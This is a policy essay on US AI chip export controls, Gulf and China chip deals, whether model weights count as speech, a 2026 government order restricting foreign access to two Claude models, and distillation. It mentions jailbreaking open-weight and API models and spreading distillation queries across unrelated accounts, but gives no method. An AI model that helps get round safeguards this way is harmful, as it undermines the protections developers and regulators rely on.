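Instead of using a compute threshold, governments could test what a model can do, for instance whether it helps a novice plan a biological attack, and require a licence if it scores above a set level. Such tests relate more directly to the harm governments worry about. They would identify an efficient model like R1 that a compute threshold misses, and the licensing rule could exempt a large model trained for something harmless.

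Tests are also slower, more expensive and less certain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that they should not be the main trigger, because no set of tests can cover every risk from an advanced system. A tester may miss an ability that a later user brings out with better prompts or further training. A developer that wants to export also has little reason to help the tester look harder. However, it can't easily hide a very large training run from the company that owns the chips.

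For export controls, timing probably matters most. A government has to decide on a shipment of chips before anyone has trained a model on them, so there is no model to test. It can only consider how many chips are going, to whom and on what conditions. Weights exist before they cross a border, so the model can be tested first, and the number of training operations can then serve only to decide which models to test. When customers send queries to a model, the developer can test it before launch and then monitor what they ask.

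Regulators can also adjust how they count operations or where they set the threshold. "Effective compute" multiplies the operations by an estimate of how much training methods have improved, so a run as efficient as V3's counts for more than its raw total. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, and BIS would have met the same difficulty in estimating how many operations it took to match the best open model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a simpler method, which is to have experts revise the threshold regularly. The European Commission can already update its threshold without a new law. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, an AI developer that would have to comply with such rules, also asks for thresholds that change over time and for clearer instructions on how to count operations.

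Better training methods are a reason to lower the limit, because they make smaller training runs dangerous. But Heim and Koessler think regulators should raise it if testing shows that models above it are less risky than officials feared. An export agency has less freedom than a domestic regulator to correct a mistake in either direction. If the limit is too low, customers may sign contracts with Huawei before the agency raises it, and if the limit is too high, the chips will already be abroad by the time the agency lowers it.

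## May 2025 to autumn 2026: negotiated deals and reciprocity conditions

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. According to Steptoe, the Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" to share American AI technology with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. Steptoe noted speculation that the administration might bring chips into its trade negotiations, which would let countries outside the trusted group bargain for better access, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did within days.

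Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises the three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. The first warned about chips used to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries, and also covered Americans who knowingly helped with such training. The second listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips and told sellers what to ask new customers and cloud providers. The third said that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in violation of US export law, so anyone using them anywhere in the world risked violating it too and being penalised. The Diffusion Rule had instead offered companies more American chips if they avoided advanced Chinese ones.

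Since October 2023, Chinese-owned companies had needed a licence for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule then added a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, it did not make clear whether sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that wants stricter controls, takes this as a sign that American companies had been selling to such subsidiaries without licences.

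That inference is reasonable because BIS also let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence. But FDD has no figure for these sales, and its main evidence of their scale is a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many other customers were also buying chips. FDD also points out that the new guidance did not require chip companies to do more to check where their products ended up.

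### Was the announcement itself a rule?

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, but that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out.

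The department said the announcement was only the start of a process. It relied on a court test under which an agency's action is final only once the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule. The order to stop enforcement was also not provisional, and the department had not published a draft or asked for comments.

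The department had a better argument in enforcement discretion, since every agency has to choose which violations to pursue. GAO had previously accepted the Education Department's delay of penalties for missed student-loan payments, under which borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. By contrast, GAO thought the Commerce Department had in practice removed the duties themselves, for every company at once. Commerce had called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told GAO that not enforcing it would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". That claim is hard to reconcile with its position that the policy was an internal matter.

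The decision did not make BIS resume enforcement, but it created a risk for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the announcement would have a good defence, but it could not be certain that a later administration would accept it. Pillsbury added that BIS might soon formally rescind the rule, but that it was unclear how a replacement would treat past exports.

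### The agreement with the UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after the announcement, President Trump attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned five-gigawatt data-center campus. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, starting with one gigawatt, and operate it with American partners. The computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

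The official statements did not say how many chips the UAE would receive. The most often quoted figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, came from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The figure is best read as a reported ceiling, since nothing public obliged the United States to approve that many.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the matching as dollar for dollar. The two measures could give quite different results, because a gigawatt of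 data center may cost more in one country than in the other.

The UAE's best-known commitment was to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes this money as "previously committed", so the chip agreement could at most have accelerated it. The promise to match data centers was therefore more clearly made in return for the chips.

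The arrangements for checking performance were limited. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provided for a joint working group to be set up within 30 days to monitor progress. It set no deadline for the investments and specified no consequences if either side fell short. An official account of the working group, UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, connects chip exports to closer alignment on export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

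The United States could still enforce the agreement by approving chips in stages. Tom's Hardware reports that the first licences covered only chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, and that G42 received none. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval was larger than the basic three-year allocation that the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country.

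In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allies could buy AI chips if one approved American company ran the data center and another ran the cloud service, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. These approvals also relaxed that condition, since G42 and Humain were not American companies.

### July 2026: the bargain becomes a regulation

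In July 2026 BIS wrote much of the arrangement into the EAR. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise weapons concerns and into Country Group A:5, which gets some of the most favourable treatment. But BIS did not give everyone in the UAE free access to AI chips. It kept the licence requirement and exempted three kinds of buyer:

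- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and the related company Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Any other company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The exemption covers a sale only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Exempt sales are still subject to the controls on weapons and military uses.

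The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS said the two would have to apply again if they had not become American companies by then, but it did not say what becoming an American company would involve. An expiry date is weaker than a penalty and does not affect chips delivered before the deadline, but it forces a new decision without requiring American officials to prove that anyone broke a promise.

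In explaining the upgrade, BIS praised the UAE's export controls and said it had an officer stationed there. It also cited the UAE's investment in the United States and its role in the US military operation Epic Fury. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS did not say how much the UAE had built or financed so far.

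### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The Saudi agreement followed in November 2025 and was vaguer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) says an AI memorandum gives the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. According to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), the State Department said the partnership included the supply of advanced semiconductors.

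Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in American infrastructure, technology and industry from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The agreements also covered F-35 fighter aircraft, nearly 300 tanks, nuclear power and critical minerals. The White House did not mention a promise to build matching data centers in the United States, give a number of chips, or name a consequence if the investment failed to appear. The security and reporting requirements were in the licence for Humain, and BIS said it would monitor them.

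### January 2026: chips for China

In January 2026 BIS changed its policy on selling advanced chips to China itself. Since 2022 it had reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it would consider applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but larger and faster memory.

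A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly compensates for the fact that TPP ignores memory. Both limits are well above the old restrictions. In 2023, BIS began controlling chips at a TPP of 4,800, less than a quarter of the new ceiling.

The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will deny the license. This is odd because the Malaysian government may cooperate with American inspectors, whereas the Chinese government is the target of the controls. BIS did not explain the difference.

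Some of the conditions an applicant must meet protect American customers more than American security. The applicant must show that exports to China will not delay orders in the United States or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers.

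An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before any shipment leaves. The laboratory chooses the sample and can have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The test should stop a company from shipping a faster chip under the name of a permitted one, but it cannot show who uses the chips once they reach China.

#### Conditions on renting the chips out

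BIS dealt with that problem by setting conditions on remote access. To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to find out who will rent the chips remotely and list any intended users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer must not give remote access to military users or to companies that BIS has blacklisted.

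If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that the buyer and its customers will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. This condition on chip sales restored part of the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which BIS was not enforcing at the time. It is broader than that control in one respect, because it covers weights of any size. Read literally, it would also stop a Chinese developer that rented H200s from publishing its model, although BIS did not mention open weights. A developer that bought chips only for its own use would not face this condition.

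These promises are much harder to check than the speed of a chip. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but it would depend heavily on a Chinese company to report its customers accurately. The Chinese government might also press the company to serve a customer it had promised to exclude. BIS could then refuse further licences, but could not easily recover the chips.

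#### A cap that grows with American sales

BIS also limited exports to China to 50 percent of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States. In its explanation BIS describes this as a share of units shipped. The regulation itself counts aggregate TPP, from the date when the chip first went on sale to American customers until the date of the application. For a single model with one specification, the two measures give the same answer:

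total exports to China ≤ 0.5 × total American shipments to date

If a company has sold 200,000 H200s to American customers, it can send up to 100,000 to China. If its American sales later reach 600,000, the limit rises to 300,000, so it can apply to export another 200,000 without any change to the BIS rule. The table uses hypothetical sales and assumes that all the exported chips work together on one model at 40 percent of their peak speed.

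| American shipments to date | Limit for China | Aggregate TPP of exports | Days to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 29 |
| 600,000 | 300,000 | 4.75 billion | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 7.92 billion | 6 |

Even the smallest of these totals would exceed what a developer needs for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled weights. If the danger begins once a foreign developer can complete such a run, the cap would not prevent it. BIS, however, wanted to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, and a ratio suits that purpose. If the company sold the chip only in the United States and China, China could receive at most a third of the chips sold.

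A useful side effect of the ratio is that a controlled chip designed only for China would have a limit of zero, because it would have no American sales. The limit also stops growing once American customers move to newer chips, since it depends on sales of the same model. But a company with eager Chinese buyers has a reason to discount its older chips in the United States, because every two extra chips sold there allow one more export. Each qualifying model also has its own limit, so China could receive half as many H200s as American customers and, in addition, half as many MI325Xs.

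The cap is based on all American shipments since launch, including chips that have since broken or been retired, so over time China could hold more than half as many working H200s as the United States. The Diffusion Rule's country allocation, by contrast, excluded broken chips.

### A share of the revenue

FDD also reports that the Commerce Department authorised sales of more powerful chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. But the January rule does not mention such a payment, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that the government can demand one. The US Constitution forbids taxes or duties on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application.

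The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay and that a voluntary payment is neither a tax nor a fee. That argument would be more convincing if the companies could have exported the chips without paying. A company that needs a licence may have commercial reasons to accept an unlawful condition, and the same reasons would discourage it from suing the agency that will decide its next application.

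A revenue share is a price on exports, but unlike the right price in Weitzman's analysis, it does not reflect harm. A 20% share would give the government $6,000 from a chip sold for $30,000, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory used it. Unlike an ordinary pollution tax, the charge would also give the government a financial interest in licensing the exports it was supposed to restrain.

### The exports programme and the withdrawn draft

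The administration also promoted exports. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-center equipment, models and software. The government can support selected packages with diplomacy and finance, but the companies still have to follow export law. The program gives foreign governments another reason to deal with Washington, but they still don't know in advance how many chips they can expect.

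The Commerce Department submitted a draft general rule on global AI chip exports for White House review in February 2026, under the name "AI Action Plan Implementation". It withdrew the draft on 13 March without announcing a replacement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The existing chip controls continued to apply, but a country that wanted the same treatment as the UAE still had no published list of conditions to meet.

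### Comparing three forms of reciprocity

The UAE's promise to match its data centers with equally large ones in the United States is reciprocity in kind. Like the cap on chips for China, it sets a ratio without limiting the total. It also addresses the concern behind the Diffusion Rule's 50 percent limit, that American computing power will move abroad, but it does not reduce the risk that chips in Abu Dhabi will be stolen or misused.

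Buildings and power lines are easy to count but harder to credit to a particular investor. For example, an Emirati fund might buy a small stake in a one-gigawatt data center in Texas that its owners would have built anyway. The published terms do not say whether the UAE could count the whole gigawatt, only its share, or nothing toward the reciprocity condition. The timing also favours the country that receives chips, because chips can arrive within months while a data center takes years to build. Approving the chips in stages reduces this problem.

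Payments are simpler to administer because the government can calculate a share of revenue from sales records and collect it at once, without having to decide whether an investment is new. They also do the least for security. A payment might compensate the United States for some of the risk, but the same buyers still have the same chips.

Of the three, only matching controls directly reduce the risk. If the UAE checks its own importers and refuses access to Chinese military users, American officials have less to fear from each shipment. But a government can pass a law much faster than it can train inspectors, and the United States can tell whether a law has passed more easily than whether it is enforced.

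G42 is piloting a system that uses cryptography to track every job running on its American chips, so that US partners can see unauthorised use in real time, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. This could fix the main weakness of controls on rented computing power, which is that the data center keeps the records. But the system is only a pilot, the embassy promoting it represents an interested government, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it voluntary. Even a perfect record of an account's activity would not reveal that its owner was secretly acting for someone else.

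Reciprocity conditions also change what chip diversion would mean for both sides. Evidence of diversion is a clear reason to stop a sale that depends only on security, but if the sale also depends on investment, military cooperation and payments, US officials have to weigh the diversion against everything else they would lose. The UAE also has more to lose from a scandal if its fighter aircraft, funds and data centers all depend on good relations with Washington.

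### Do sales spread American technology or give away the lead?

The administration thinks selling chips will make other countries depend on American technology. Lutnick described the UAE agreement as extending the "American tech stack" to a strategic partner. Engineers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips, and companies that build their services on American clouds, will find it hard to switch to Huawei later. The Gulf states also have capital and energy, which American AI companies need. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "not hedging" between American and Chinese suppliers.

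This argument is fairly strong for the UAE, where American companies run much of the infrastructure and the government wants a close relationship. But the ambassador's statement is a promise from a customer seeking more chips, and the $1.4 trillion does not show how hard it would be for Emirati companies to switch suppliers.

Critics of the Gulf agreements worry about what the United States gives up to get this influence. In a *Washington Post* article quoted by The National (2025), Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected to placing so many chips in a "conflict-prone region" and warned that the decision would be hard to reverse. They also worried that China might gain access to the technology. A group of Senate Democrats called the announcements "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions". Better security and customer checks address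 part of this objection, but they do not protect a data center from a missile attack or from a future government with different allies.

For China, the argument that sales create dependence is weaker. FDD cites a *New York Times* report from June 2026 that the Chinese armed forces had sought Nvidia chips before and after the US controls, for units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. They kept buying Nvidia chips even as a growing share of the chips they used came from Huawei. FDD takes this as evidence that China still lacks good domestic alternatives. The administration also needs that to be true for American chips to keep their hold on the market. But Huawei's growing share suggests that China can use American chips while it develops replacements. In that case, sales would give Chinese developers more computing power now without making them dependent for long.

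## 2025 and 2026: model weights after the US control lapsed

From May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, no American export rule in practice treated model weights as sensitive in themselves. An item outside the enforced entries on the control list usually needs a licence only for heavily sanctioned countries, blacklisted buyers and forbidden uses such as weapons work. A company in California could apparently have sold a copy of its best model to a Malaysian bank without a licence, though it risked objections from a later administration. The leading closed-model developers had little interest in selling copies, because they made their money by selling access.

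AI capabilities also crossed borders as Chinese developers published the weights of increasingly strong models and foreign customers used American closed models through APIs, in some cases allegedly to train competing models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two American models for almost three weeks, without issuing a public rule.

### What export law can reach once weights are public

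Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. Users can fine-tune the model or "jailbreak" it by finding prompts that get around the safeguards. The number of copies alone makes recall impractical. Downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion by mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

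Under US law, publishing model weights ends most of the government's authority over them, provided that the developer doesn't restrict further sharing. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out that an open-weight model's exemption would therefore depend on its licence. A developer that let anyone download its weights but forbade them to share copies might not have qualified.

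Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". One obvious chokepoint before release is the computing power needed to train the model. A government can also control private transfers of unpublished weights, as BIS did in its conditions for renting out H200s in China. The decision to publish is much harder to control. The US government has little power over a Chinese company that publishes weights from Beijing, and an American company could challenge a ban in court.

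After a developer releases a model's weights, a government can still control the chips that run the model, but this does little to stop small users. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Even under the Diffusion Rule, a single buyer could have imported more than a hundred times that many H100s each year without a licence.

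Export law can still restrict what people do with a published model. An American who knowingly helps a foreign missile programme adapt one may need a licence for that work, even though the weights are free to download. National Law Review warns American companies that they could violate export law through the way they use Chinese models. For example, an engineer who pastes a controlled design into a chatbot hosted in China has probably exported it. The engineer could avoid sending the design abroad by running the same model on the company's own computers.

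An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Most universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to train a leading model, so they will build on whatever is available.

This argument is good for models that Chinese developers can already match, but weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models, according to National Law Review. If that gap is typical, a control on American open weights could delay the spread of a new ability by some months. That might be enough time to repair vulnerable software before everyone has a model that can find the flaws, but it would help much less against a danger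 with no quick defence.

### Whether weights are speech

If the government required a licence to publish weights, an American developer could argue that the requirement violated the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Two federal appeals courts concluded around 2000 that the source code of encryption programs was protected, but neither had to decide whether a file of numbers produced by training would be.

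#### The case that weights are functional objects

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, starts by distinguishing weights from source code. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody wrote the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 one by one, and a programmer would learn almost nothing from reading them. In this respect weights are more like object code, on which the majority in *Bernstein* gave no opinion.

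*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, a developer could publish a paper explaining how it trained a model but might need a licence to release the weights. The distinction suits export control fairly well, because a foreign reader of the paper would still need the chips, data and money to train the model.

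#### The case that weights are speech

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that large language models are models of expressive activity, and that their composition and the way developers make them give them a clear claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The article accepts that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but says they would have to be more precise about what they were regulating.

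*The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who thinks it should count for "quite a bit" that the technology is a large *language* model. Ball also wants litigants to go beyond the old claim that code is speech and show that people express themselves by creating, distributing and using frontier AI.

The main difficulty with this argument is that something made from speech isn't necessarily speech itself. A table of word frequencies in English novels comes entirely from expressive writing, but it isn't a novel. The table still conveys information, though, and researchers study weights for information about how models work. Rozenshtein's distinction is therefore less clear than it seems, because people can use instruments to learn from a file they can't read directly.

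#### Whose speech is it?

Identifying the speaker is also difficult. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. The article concludes that such answers are not well understood as communication from one human to another, but it does not claim that AI systems, their weights and their outputs raise no First Amendment issues. A defender of the speech view could reply that readers have an interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it.

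The functional argument seems stronger for most commercial transfers. A company that privately sells weights to a bank supplies a working product, and the bank has little interest in studying the numbers. A university laboratory that publishes weights so that others can test its findings has a much better claim to be communicating. A court could therefore protect some releases of weights but not all transfers. This means a licensing rule that covered publication would face more legal risk than the Diffusion Rule, which exempted published weights.

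#### Licensing with safeguards

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible for a government that expects lawsuits, because it would make a court less likely to strike down the whole system. Mark and Scher propose four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify its restrictions. The encryption rules of the 1990s failed on several of these points.

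Each safeguard would be harder to apply to a new model than to a short encryption program. A clear standard might name a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, but officials would need reliable tests for it. Testing takes time, but developers want a quick answer because their models may be out of date within a year. The evidence of danger may be secret, in which case a judge would have to weigh it without showing the developer all of it.

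If officials wrongly refuse permission to publish a model, the developer loses months and the public loses the use of it, but a judge can allow publication later. No later decision can withdraw the copies once a judge has wrongly allowed publication. The government therefore has a fair argument for holding a release back while a court hears the case. There is also reason to insist on a short deadline, since a government could otherwise win any dispute by waiting until the model was obsolete.

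Mark and Scher point to the approval systems for aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear plants as tested templates for licensing AI. These systems show that regulators can examine complex technology before people use it. They are less helpful on the constitutional problem, because aircraft makers do not usually claim that their aircraft are a form of expression.

### Developers' own restrictions

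A developer that offers a model only through its API can refuse customers without proving to a court that they are dangerous. American developers had long limited the countries they served. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic also began banning customers based on which company owned them, not just where they were located.

BIS had made the same change for chips two years earlier, also because a Chinese company could avoid a ban based only on location by opening an office in a place like Singapore.

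A private ban can be quicker and broader than a licensing rule, but the developer has fewer means of enforcing it. It can check company registers and payment details, but it cannot compel a customer to name its real owner. If the customer buys through a reseller, the developer may know only the reseller. The developer also loses revenue from every customer it turns away and can relax its policy whenever it likes, so a government that relies on such bans depends on commercial decisions that may change with the market.

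### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss, citing Anthropic, explain that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted users because of the risks in cybersecurity and biology.

That Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, Khawam explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

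To comply with the June order, a developer would have needed to know the nationality of each person typing a question, including every employee of an American law firm or bank. Checking a corporate customer's ownership, which a developer can do once when the customer signs up, would not have been enough.

#### The reasons for the order

A US official confirmed that the order existed, but the reasons for it are less certain. According to Anthropic, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way to jailbreak Fable's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for this concern. Gizmodo cites media reports that Amazon researchers had found the workarounds, and that officials were already worried about entities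 connected to China having access to Mythos.

If the jailbreak was the main concern, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy. An American criminal could use the same method, and most of the foreigners who lost access had no interest in it. Repairing the safeguards would be a better fix, and Fable did return with additional ones. Officials may have turned to export law because it let them act quickly on a model already in use, although its licence requirements mainly concern foreigners.

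#### The legal basis

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, describes the June order in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* as an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions. McGuire says the Biden administration generally exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. The June order applied the idea behind that rule to every non-American in the United States.

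National Law Review says the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on BIS's controls on military-intelligence uses. It would be difficult to justify such a broad order on either basis. In its 2014 opinion on cloud software, BIS found that a foreign customer who used a program on an American server did not receive the program. A Fable user likewise received answers but not the weights. An order aimed at military-intelligence uses would not ordinarily cover civilian uses, such as a Canadian paralegal summarising a contract.

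The government could argue instead that the answers themselves are exports. Just Security contends that existing law already covers some of them. The State Department's rules on military technology define "technical data" by its function, so a controlled weapon design might count whether an engineer or a model wrote it. According to the article, neither the State Department nor BIS had given authoritative guidance on this. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the answer contains, because it would support requiring a licence for the weapon design but hardly for the paralegal's summary.

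Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and employed Canadians in Canada, soon challenged the order in court. It asked for a preliminary injunction, claiming that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, as MLex (2026) reported on 24 June. The claims MLex lists are all statutory, so it was unclear whether the case would test whether models are speech.

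#### How the order ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June for "certain trusted partners" and ended it on 30 June, according to National Law Review and Digital Policy Alert's timeline. In a notice that day, reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available again from 1 July. National Law Review reported later in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. The order does not by itself explain that limit, since it had ended for both models, and Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos to a small group.

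The order would fall well short of the safeguards Mark and Scher propose. The government published no standard for when a model needs a licence, and it published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register. Other developers could only guess what might lead the government to send them a similar letter.

The order did show how quickly a government can stop API access. Users lost the model within hours, and the government could restore access once it was satisfied. Such a suspension would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. Its speed and reversibility make temporary suspension a reasonable tool for an urgent and specific danger.

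But foreign customers also saw how easily they could lose a service they depended on. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". National Law Review reports that he thought this would hurt American AI companies too. The administration's case for selling chips abroad depends on persuading other countries to rely on American technology, and the June order gave those countries a reason to look for alternatives.

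The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that American government evaluators at CAISI called "probably the most capable" of its kind. Another Lawfare article treats the release as evidence against the idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to others. Z.ai had presumably planned the release before the order, so the timing is weak evidence. CAISI's evaluation is more useful, because it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. A foreigner who lost access to Fable could therefore still download a model that was only moderately worse, and the order protected Americans only from what those six months of progress had made possible.

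### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a model's capabilities through an API without transferring its weights. Companies openly distil their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation needs far less material than ordinary training. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to ten billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. The answers could not replace the original training, but they may improve a model that has already had it. Ten million questions from one customer would stand out to the developer of the model being distilled, but if they came from many apparently unrelated customers, the developer would have to work out that they were connected.

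Export law is poorly suited to this kind of transfer because it applies to items one at a time, while the harm comes from the whole collection. Most of the answers would be ordinary mathematics or programming, and none would need a licence under Just Security's reading.

#### The accusations of July 2026

The dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. National Law Review reports that K3 overtook Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had led before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. He warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese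 open models in retaliation.

K3's ranking is not good evidence of distillation. A developer might catch up by copying a competitor or by having good researchers and enough chips, and the leaderboard would look the same either way. Better evidence would come from the American developers' records of who queried their models and what they asked, but outsiders can't usually examine these. Those developers have a strong commercial interest in restrictions on free competitors, though this doesn't make their accusations false.

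Critics replied that the government was targeting the wrong conduct. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the misconduct the government described was fraudulent API access and chip smuggling, not the publication of weights. This is persuasive on the choice of remedy. The obvious response to a company opening accounts under false names is to detect the fraud, and a restriction on open weights would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong.

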